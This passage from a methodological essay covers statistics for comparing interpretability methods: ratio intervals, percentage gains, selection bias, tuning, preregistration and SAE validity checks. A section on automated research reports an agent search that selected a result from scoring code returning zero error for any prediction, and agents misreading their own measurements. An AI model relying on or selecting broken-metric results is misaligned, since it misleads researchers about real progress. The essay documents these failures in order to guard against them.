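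$$T(\rho)=\frac{\bar y-\rho\bar x}{\sqrt{s_y^2-2\rho s_{xy}+\rho^2s_x^2}},$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard errors and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two averages. The confidence set contains every $\rho$ that the test does not reject.

In each invented example below, the new method scores 50% higher than the baseline. Both scores have a standard error of 0.010, their errors are independent, and the multiplier for 95% confidence is 1.96.

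| Baseline | New method | Delta-method interval for the ratio | Fieller set for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.62 to 2.38 | 0.86 to 3.09 |
| 0.020 | 0.030 | −0.27 to 3.27 | 0.43 to 75 |
| 0.016 | 0.024 | −0.71 to 3.71 | above 0.24 or below −6.2 |
| 0.010 | 0.015 | −2.03 to 5.03 | every value |

When the baseline is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, Fieller's method gives a finite interval, though it can be very wide. Below that point the confidence set has no upper limit, because a true baseline very close to zero would make the ratio arbitrarily large. In the last row, the data don't rule out any value of the ratio. They do constrain the absolute difference, which is 0.005 with an interval from −0.023 to 0.033.

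The delta method always gives a finite interval, which is a defect here. Franz cites a theorem that any procedure unable to produce unbounded intervals can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method put it below 10. The ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness as the delta method, but a modified version that resamples $T$ instead of the ratio avoids it. Reporting a percentage only when its interval is finite doesn't solve the problem, because this selection can also make the stated confidence level far too high.

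Franz's rule of thumb is that the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap are safe when the coefficient of variation (CV) of the denominator is below one third. A single TPP top-10 score on the 16,000-feature SAE has a CV of 39%, which is too high, but averaging five scorings lowers it to about 17%.

### Averaging percentage gains

With several datasets, one can average the percentage gains or calculate the percentage gain in the average score. Suppose a new method raises one score from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers another from 0.80 to 0.76. The changes of +200% and −5% average to a gain of 97.5%, but both methods have an average score of 0.41, so the gain in the average score is zero. Averaging the percentage gains gives most weight to the datasets with the lowest baseline scores, where noise affects the percentages most.

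In Franz's simulations, confidence intervals for the mean of individual ratios often missed the true ratio of the means. They missed it more often with 500 pairs of measurements than with 20, because the intervals narrowed around a biased value.

Percentage gains and losses are also asymmetric. A score that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value. *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* (Trkulja and Hrabač, 2020) gives the example of one patient whose measurement doubles and another whose measurement halves. The ratios 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, which looks like a 25% gain even though the two changes cancel. Their geometric mean, $\sqrt{2\times0.5}$, is 1. It can be calculated by averaging the logs of the ratios and exponentiating the result.

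A geometric mean suits quantities that are always positive and tend to change by a factor, such as training time, memory use or reconstruction error. It also gives consistent answers whichever method is the baseline. If B takes 1.25 times as long as A on average, A takes 0.8 times as long as B. It doesn't suit SCR or TPP, whose scores can be zero or negative. It also doesn't fix the problem in the two-dataset example, where the geometric mean of the ratios 3 and 0.95 still shows a gain of 69%, all of it from a score that started at 0.02.

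### Scores that are already ratios

Several interpretability scores contain a division before anyone calculates a percentage gain. Both Karvonen and colleagues and *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train more stable SAEs, use a score for how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

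Here $H$ is the model's prediction loss, where lower is better. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero.

Zeroing a whole layer can raise the loss so much that even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model and 12.0 with the layer's activations zeroed. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 scores 0.98, and one that raises it to 2.1 scores 0.99. The second SAE adds half as much loss as the first, but its score is only about 1% higher.

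SCR is the share of an accuracy gap closed by removing features. An error of 0.01 in the measured accuracy moves the score by 0.03 if the gap is 0.30, but by 0.20 if the gap is only 0.05. A percentage gain on such a score is a percentage of a percentage. A rise in SCR from 0.20 to 0.25 is a 25% gain, but with a gap of 0.30 it amounts to 0.015 in accuracy. Readers can work out these effects only if a paper gives the accuracies or losses behind the score.

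Scores can depend on their starting point even when they involve no explicit division. TPP, for example, measures drops in probe accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a real language model generally scored much higher than SAEs trained on a randomly initialised one, except on TPP. They caution against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so the drops are not comparable.

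### Scores with a high floor

Many scores stay well above zero even for a useless explanation. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its activation threshold until its L0 matched that of a trained SAE. On a reduced version of sparse probing with five features, the random SAE reached 0.744 and the trained one 0.858. The trained SAE's score is 15% higher, which makes the benefit of training sound small.

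One remedy is to measure from the floor:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{reference}-\text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a new SAE reaches 0.870 on the same test. Its raw score is 1.4% above the trained SAE's, but its distance above the floor is 11% greater (0.126 against 0.114). The second percentage may describe the gain better, but it is no stronger as evidence, because rescaling multiplies the gain and the noise by the same factor. The floor is also noisy and depends on the test, so a paper should state how the floor was obtained.

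Autointerpretability scores have a high baseline because a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on about ten of SAEBench's fourteen texts, or 71% of the time. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.694 and the trained one scored 0.790.

Percentage gains over a random SAE are not meaningful on SCR and TPP, because the random SAE scores close to zero on both. On TPP, the trained SAE scored 0.046 and the random one 0.002, a ratio of 23. On SCR, the scores were 0.208 and −0.002, a ratio of −104.

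*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which some weights stay frozen at random values. On sparse probing with five features, it describes the gaps as modest, at 3–8%. If a trained SAE has an accuracy of 0.85, an 8% reduction to 0.78 is harder to call modest, because it removes about a fifth of the SAE's margin over random guessing (0.50).

### Percentage change in clinical trials

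Medical researchers often measure patients before and after treatment and compare the percentage changes. In *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome*, Vickers (2001) simulated a trial with 100 patients to see how much this reduces statistical power. Pain averaged 50 on a 100-point scale before treatment. Afterwards it averaged 50 in the control group and 45 in the treated group, with a standard deviation of 10 throughout. The table gives the power of four analyses for three levels of correlation between patients' scores before and after treatment.

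| What the analysis compares | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Absolute change | 50.7% | 70.5% | 97.7% |
| Percentage change | 45.1% | 67.0% | 97.1% |
| Final score, adjusted for baseline | 72.3% | 82.3% | 98.6% |

The last row is analysis of covariance, a regression of the form

$$\text{final score}=\text{constant}+\beta_1\times\text{baseline}+\beta_2\times\text{group}.$$

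The data determine how much of the baseline to subtract, whereas an absolute change always subtracts all of it. The estimate of $\beta_2$ is the treatment effect.

Percentage change is fragile, though it looks only slightly worse than absolute change in the table. When Vickers doubled both the standard deviations and the treatment effect, its power fell to 18%, 33% and 63%, because more patients had baselines close to zero. The power of the other three analyses stayed the same. The simulated treatment lowered everyone's pain by the same expected amount, which might favour absolute measures, so Vickers also tried one that lowered pain by 10% on average. Absolute change still gave the smaller p-value about 65% of the time.

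Dividing by the baseline also doesn't correct for a chance imbalance between the groups. Patients with unusually bad baseline scores tend to improve anyway, which favours whichever group started worse. Clifton and Clifton (2019) show in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that change scores are always correlated with the baseline, usually negatively. Vickers recommends using analysis of covariance for the test and confidence interval, then dividing by the mean baseline if readers want a percentage.

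The same advice applies when researchers test two auditing tools on different sets of models and know how well an auditor does on each model without a tool. If both tools run on every model, paired differences already cancel the baseline. Percentage gains would reintroduce it, because the difference between two percentage gains is the gap between the tools' scores divided by that model's baseline. The same gap would then count eight times as much on a model with a baseline of 0.10 as on one with a baseline of 0.80.

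### Absolute and relative effects together

CONSORT is the main reporting guideline for randomised trials. For outcomes that either happen or don't, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* handles the choice of denominator by asking for both an absolute and a relative effect, each with a confidence interval. In its example, 31.9% of one group and 38.2% of the other died or still needed oxygen. The risk ratio is 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93), and the risk difference is −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7). The guideline asks for both because doctors and the public tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure.

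*Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials followed this advice. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests that the advice may be stricter than necessary, because the rate in each group plus one effect measure arguably gives readers the full picture without a second formal test.

An auditing agent's success rate is this kind of outcome. In *AuditBench*, it rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then taught not to confess, an absolute gain of 6.7 percentage points and a relative gain of 17%. For continuous scores, CONSORT expects each group's mean and standard deviation along with the difference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation, for example a one-feature probing accuracy of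 0.765 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five training seeds. Readers can calculate differences and ratios from such figures, but they can't recover the scores if a paper reports only "improves by 12%".

### When a ratio is the better summary

Ratios are natural for quantities with a true zero, such as hours of computation. They are also useful when the work or harm caused by errors is proportional to the number of errors. If people must correct every mistake a probe makes, raising its accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96 reduces their work by a fifth.

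A ratio may also carry over better to new settings than a difference. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes that relative effects are generally more stable than absolute ones across patients with different levels of risk. If a new SAE design halves the absorption rate on every model tested, halving is a better prediction for the next model than a drop of any fixed number of points. This may not hold for interpretability metrics in general, but a researcher with results from several models can check whether the ratios or the differences vary less.

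None of the five comparison papers bases its main conclusion on a percentage gain. Karvonen and colleagues count wins, which leaves out the size of the gains. *Pando* gives its gains in percentage points. The other three mostly rank methods in words and report the scores themselves.

The same result can look larger or smaller depending on which percentage is reported. In *Pando*, relevance patching raises accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%, which is a gain of 4.7 points, a 6% increase in accuracy or a 19% cut in errors. Matryoshka SAEs explain 70% of the variance and BatchTopK SAEs explain 72%, so Matryoshka SAEs explain 3% less or leave 7% more unexplained. In *AxBench*, prompting scores 442% higher than SAEs at steering, but its average is 0.894 out of a possible 2. On the Mary-and-John task in *MIB*, circuits from ordinary attribution patching are 7.5 times as far from the full model as those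 from the best method (0.15 against 0.02). Since the published scores have only two decimal places, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 10.

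## Tuning, selection and choices made after seeing results

A paper usually reports only some of the versions its authors tried. If they choose which version to report after seeing the scores, the chosen one looks better than it is.

### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE with each of ten equally good variants of a recipe and scores each SAE once. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest exceeds the common mean by about $1.5\sigma$ on average.

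| Variants tried | Average lead of the best over the common mean | Chance that the best beats one equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56\sigma$ | 67% |
| 4 | $1.03\sigma$ | 80% |
| 10 | $1.54\sigma$ | 91% |
| 100 | $2.51\sigma$ | 99% |
| 2,500 | about $3.5\sigma$ | 99.96% |

The last column follows from symmetry. The ten variants and the baseline are equally good, so each of the eleven SAEs is equally likely to come first, and the baseline does so only one time in eleven.

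Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It shrinks when the variants really differ, but it doesn't disappear. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a model in which the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and $e$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $s$ and $e$ are both 0.01, the best of ten variants leads the average by about 0.022, and half of that lead is luck.

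Testing the winner again removes the bias, provided the new scores play no part in the choice. As before, a claim about one trained SAE needs only new scorings of that SAE, but a claim about its recipe needs new training runs. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.010 between training runs and 0.009 between scorings, the best of ten equally good variants is expected to lead by about 0.021. Scoring the same SAE again, with a new evaluation seed and new texts, lowers its expected lead to 0.011, because the choice also favoured a lucky training run. Only training the recipe again on new seeds lowers the expected lead to zero.

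Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction for a task and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 held-out questions. The gap was 1 to 5 points when the set had 256 questions. In the task of sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

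Stricter rules for accepting a new version of the instruction didn't reliably lead to better final instructions. However, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, for a tenth of the search's nominal cost. The remaining error is still as large as a typical gain in these experiments, so a small fresh test gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate.

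### Unequal tuning

Testing on fresh data can't correct for tuning one method more than another. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each has a true score that varies across settings with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and runs the old one at a default that is no better than average. The new method will lead by about 0.037. That lead will persist on new texts and new seeds because the chosen settings are better, but the old method would have gained as much from the same search.

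In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of trials. Researchers can calculate this curve from a random search they have already run. If four random settings scored 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, the expected best of two is the average of the higher score in each of the six pairs, or 0.793. The paper's formula also counts drawing the same setting twice, which lowers the result to 0.785. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the paper's estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one.

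Which of two methods scores higher can depend on the number of trials, meaning how many settings are tried for each. On a task of grading the sentiment of sentences, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but lower with more. The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or time. One training run took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network (on different hardware), so equal time would allow logistic regression about 25 times as many trials. Readers need the number of trials to judge such a comparison, but only 10% of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference reported it, while 74% reported at least some of the best settings.

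Unequal comparisons misled researchers in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Many papers claimed to improve on a 2006 method, the contrastive loss, by more than 100%. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced much of the claimed improvement to weak baselines. Some of the low baseline scores seemed to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs, and later papers kept citing those scores instead of rerunning the method. Other papers gave the new method a better network or chose settings using test accuracy.

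Musgrave and colleagues then gave every method the same network, the same 50-round search for settings with cross-validation, and ten training runs at the best settings. On a dataset of bird photographs, the 2006 method had the highest accuracy in the main test, at 68.1%. On cars it reached 81.8%, while the best newer method reached 85.5%. There was some real progress, but it was a few percentage points rather than a doubling.

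Weak baselines still produce large claims. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a tuned GPU program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as the baseline that the search had improved on. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) reports that comparing two machine-learning methods with an efficient version of the classical method cut their speed advantages by a factor of up to 20.

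One remedy is to treat the tuning procedure as part of the method. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training algorithms, recommends that new algorithms come with a stated range of settings to search and a tuning protocol, ideally one that adapts to the user's budget. Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since researchers may already know which settings work well for an established method. But a reader who knows both tuning budgets can at least see which method the comparison favors. If the less-tuned method still wins, tuning it more would only strengthen the result.

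The same question applies to the ready-made Gemma SAEs in *MIB*, *AxBench* and *Pando*. Nobody had tuned their training for these tests, so a tuned SAE might have done better.

### Undisclosed flexibility

Researchers can also select results without running a search. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher had four ordinary choices: which of two outcome measures to use, whether to add participants after a first look at the data, whether to adjust for gender, and whether to drop one of three conditions. Having any one of these choices raised the false positive rate from 5% to between about 8% and 13%, and having all four raised it to 61%.

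A researcher comparing interpretability methods chooses the layer, sparsity level, checkpoint and judging model, and decides whether to count a collapsed run. A less obvious choice is when to stop adding seeds. If two recipes are equally good and the researcher tests after every five seeds, stopping at the first significant result or after 25 seeds, the chance of wrongly finding one better is about 14%. Even an honest researcher can make this kind of error, because each decision can seem reasonable after seeing the data.

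Even a correction for noise can fail if it is chosen after seeing results. Xu and colleagues counted a maths problem as newly learned if a language model failed all 128 attempts before training and succeeded at least once afterwards. An untrained model, evaluated twice, appeared to have learned 7 of 25 such problems. Each of the seven rested on a single correct answer, so requiring two correct answers brought the false gains to zero. But they had chosen this threshold to fit the noise in one comparison, and over all 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, it still gave a false-gain rate of 5.8%.

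A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of such choices and reports all the results, as Mahale did for circuits. Suppose a comparison of two SAE recipes could reasonably use any combination of three corpora, two judging models and four sparsity levels, which gives 24 analyses. If recipe B wins in 20 of them and all four losses involve the same judge and corpus, readers can see that B's advantage is fairly robust and where it fails.

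All 24 analyses use the same trained SAEs, so the share of wins is not a p-value. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve, which adds a formal test. The researcher plots the 24 differences from smallest to largest, with a chart below showing which choices produced each one. To test the whole curve, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the recipe labels among the training runs, each time rerunning all 24 analyses and recording the median difference. If few shuffles give a median as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

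In a multiverse analysis, researchers still have to decide which choices are defensible, and they can make that decision after seeing results too. A large multiverse may also mix different questions, for instance if it includes metrics that measure different quantities.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, primary metric and analysis in a dated plan before collecting the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the outcome, which removes the incentive to hide a null result.

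Positive results became much rarer in large heart-disease trials after trial registration spread. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of treatments and preventive measures. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Ordinary care also improved over those decades, leaving less room for new treatments to help, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

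Psychology shows a similar gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of 152 ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, perhaps of findings that people already doubted. But even among those that tested new hypotheses, only half had a positive result.

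Hu and Tang give an example of preregistration in machine learning. Their early runs, with three seeds, suggested that selection on 16 questions made the bank-query instructions worse. They then wrote down five hypotheses before running a larger study with eight new seeds and new held-out questions. The harm didn't reappear, as four of the eight seeds lost accuracy and the average change was close to zero. The prediction about inflated scores held up clearly in three of four settings. In a follow-up experiment, they added four seeds after seeing the first results, disclosed this, and labelled the combined p-values exploratory.

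Researchers can explore interpretability methods freely on some models and seeds, then preregister a one-page plan and run the final comparison on others. Many would object that preregistration suits their work badly, because they often don't know which metric makes sense until they have looked at a method's output, and a plan written too early may commit them to testing the wrong thing. This is a good reason not to preregister the search for new methods. But by the time researchers claim that one method beats another, they have already chosen the method, the metric and the baseline, so the objection doesn't justify skipping a plan for that claim.

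The objection that a confirmatory study needs additional training runs is harder to dismiss. A team that can't do them can still publish the exploratory result and report how many variants it tried. A plan also doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it, as the undeclared outcomes in *COMPare* show, but it does let readers check what changed.

### When AI agents do the searching

AI agents make selection a bigger problem because they can try far more variants than a person. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on a synthetic benchmark with about 16,000 known features. In each cycle, Claude proposed an idea, trained an SAE in about 20 minutes and wrote up the result. The main score was F1, which combines recall (the share of a feature's true appearances that the SAE detects) and precision (the share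 of its detections that are correct). F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day.

Some of the ideas came from Chanin or from code that Claude found in his repository. Claude's most original contribution was to adapt an algorithm from a 2010 paper. The SAE encodes an activation, then encodes the part it failed to reconstruct and adds 0.3 times the result as a correction.

Chanin could not show that the changes help on real language models. The new encoder seemed to fail there at its original setting, and with a weaker correction he couldn't tell its effect from noise. On SAEBench, the TPP metric rose while the SCR metric fell. He estimates that testing one design change properly can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

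The rise in F1 is large enough that lucky seeds probably don't explain most of it. A more likely problem, which Chanin also suspects, is that Claude's ideas are overfitted to one synthetic model. Testing with new training seeds would not reveal this, but testing on synthetic models with different properties could. Chanin plans to build a set of such models.

In the discussion below the post, a co-author of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) suggested that many reported gains from automated research are noise. The paper used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the high-scoring ones, to search about 2,500 designs for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in validation error came from "climbing randomness", because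 some seeds happened to suit the metric. The new designs improved less on separate test data than on the validation data. The test prompts also differed in kind from the validation prompts, so noise may account for only part of the shortfall.

Some of the improvement remained on test data, where the final design had an error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the kind of probe AlphaEvolve started from. To compare designs on equal terms, Kramár and colleagues trained each on 100 seeds, picked the best seed on validation data and measured its test error. In a bootstrap over seeds, AlphaEvolve's design beat the starting design more than 96% of the time, but it performed about as well as the probe the researchers had designed by hand and selected for further work. The researchers also reduced noise during the search by scoring each design on several seeds. Averaging over four independent seeds,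 for example, halves the lead the winner gets by luck alone.

Automated search selects results caused by bugs as readily as results caused by lucky seeds. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent whose scoring code compared text labels with numbers, so the software returned an error of zero for any predictions. The search then treated that solution as its best. Agents can also discard good ideas by mistake. In one of Chanin's cycles, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *SAEScientist-Bench* that agents searching for SAE features often misread their own measurements.

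Recent systems therefore keep the final test away from the agent. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) check that the search and the final evaluation use separate data. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps the test data off the agent's machine, and a human operator runs the final evaluation after the search ends.

Gains from automated search can pass such tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held out from the search, in open-ended audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents used.

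## Whether a higher score means a better explanation

Equal tuning, fresh seeds and a held-out test can establish that one method reliably scores higher than another, but not that the score measures the quality of an explanation. A metric is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know. Counting an SAE's features, for example, would be perfectly reliable, but a higher count wouldn't mean better explanations.

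One can write method $j$'s score as

$$S_j=aQ_j+b_j+e_j,$$

where $Q_j$ is the true quality of its explanations, $a$ is how strongly the metric responds to quality, $b_j$ covers everything else about the method that raises or lowers the score, and $e_j$ is noise. The gap between two methods is then

$$S_A-S_B=a(Q_A-Q_B)+(b_A-b_B)+(e_A-e_B).$$

More seeds and more test texts shrink only the last term. If $a$ is zero, even a gap with a p-value of 0.0001 reflects only $b_A-b_B$, which is unrelated to interpretability.

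A null baseline lacks what the researcher is looking for, so its score estimates $b$. If a method barely outscores its null baseline, either its explanations are poor or the metric hardly responds to quality.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

An early check of this kind tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a network's decision. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible when random weights replace the network's learned ones.

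Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at its original random initialisation;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
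- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

A language model then explained 100 random features from each SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. But random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which autointerpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

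The features themselves differed more than the scores did. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in its most activating texts. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. One feature from an untrained network, for example, was active on the word "papers" in texts about abrasives, essay writing and vehicle documents. A feature like this is easy to describe, so it can get a high score without reflecting anything the network learned. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

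Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, and their results were more favourable to the metrics. SAEs on the trained model did better on most of them, especially sparse probing and SCR. Part of this advantage may come from the language model rather than the SAE, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed most of the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model.

### A test against 100 random networks

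*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper proposes a test that compares a trained network with $B$ random networks of the same architecture, all analysed in the same way:

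$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p=4/101\approx0.04$. Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, but only if the trained network beats all of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes predicted whether a film review was favourable from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. In the second, probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In the third, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks here kept the trained embeddings, so the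 test measured what the later layers added. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the random layers' activations still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random layers.

These tests concern what a network has learned, but researchers can use the same idea to compare methods by measuring each method's gain over its own null. Suppose probe A has an accuracy of 0.85 on a trained network and 0.80 on random ones, while probe B has 0.82 and 0.65. A is the better choice if only accurate predictions matter, but its result is weaker evidence about what the network learned, because training the network raised A's accuracy by only 0.05, compared with 0.17 for B.

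### Structure that random networks keep

A strong reply to these experiments is that random weights preserve much of the structure already in text, where each word is rare and carries meaning. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An SAE that finds a feature for "papers" in a random network may therefore be describing that network correctly.

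Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and add that random networks may also create sparse structure themselves. When they passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs. They don't settle which effect explains their main result.

Given this reply, if an SAE fails the check by getting the same score on trained and random networks, its descriptions may still be accurate, but the score is no evidence that they describe anything the network learned. For the same reason, the part-of-speech result doesn't show that BERT's early layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings, so a comparison with guessing would wrongly suggest that the later layers compute it.

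### SAEs with random parts

The experiments above randomise the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE, which is more relevant to comparing SAE designs. They built three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random initial feature directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder allows each direction to move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that help determine when each feature is active, and only its activation thresholds and decoder are trained.

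The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

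The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on autointerpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so a high score on current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

The paper's data support a weaker conclusion. Its summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on one-feature probing but scores 0.17 lower on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder matches it on RAVEL but scores 0.13 lower on five-feature probing. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.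 With only three seeds, the other comparisons are not evidence that the methods perform equally well.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because training can move its directions partway toward true features. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, that starting point is almost at right angles to any given feature, so the direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$). The encoder can also learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any decoder direction is below $10^{-315}$, but they define "within reach" as a similarity of 0.8, so the calculation doesn't rule out this partial alignment. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature. Scores then fell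 slightly, to 0.637 on one-feature probing and 0.681 on RAVEL, and this result is better evidence for the paper's argument than the main one.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an SAE with all its weights random scored lower than the trained one on all six metrics tested. These metrics therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, but they may not detect whether the SAE has learned the right directions.

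### Scores compared with known features

Synthetic data allow a direct test of validity because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Variance explained did not distinguish the four SAE designs they tested, which all scored about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%.

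Chanin tested three of the SAEBench metrics on a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features, some of which could be active only when a more general feature was. He trained 35 SAEs with room for 4,096 features each, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He also built a perfect SAE, whose decoder held the first 4,096 true features and whose encoder gave their exact strengths.

Chanin measured true quality in two ways. One is the average cosine similarity after pairing each SAE direction with a different true feature. The other is F1, which measures how accurately the SAE's features activate when the true ones do. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with both measures across the 35 trained SAEs.

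| Metric | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, $k=1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, $k=16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
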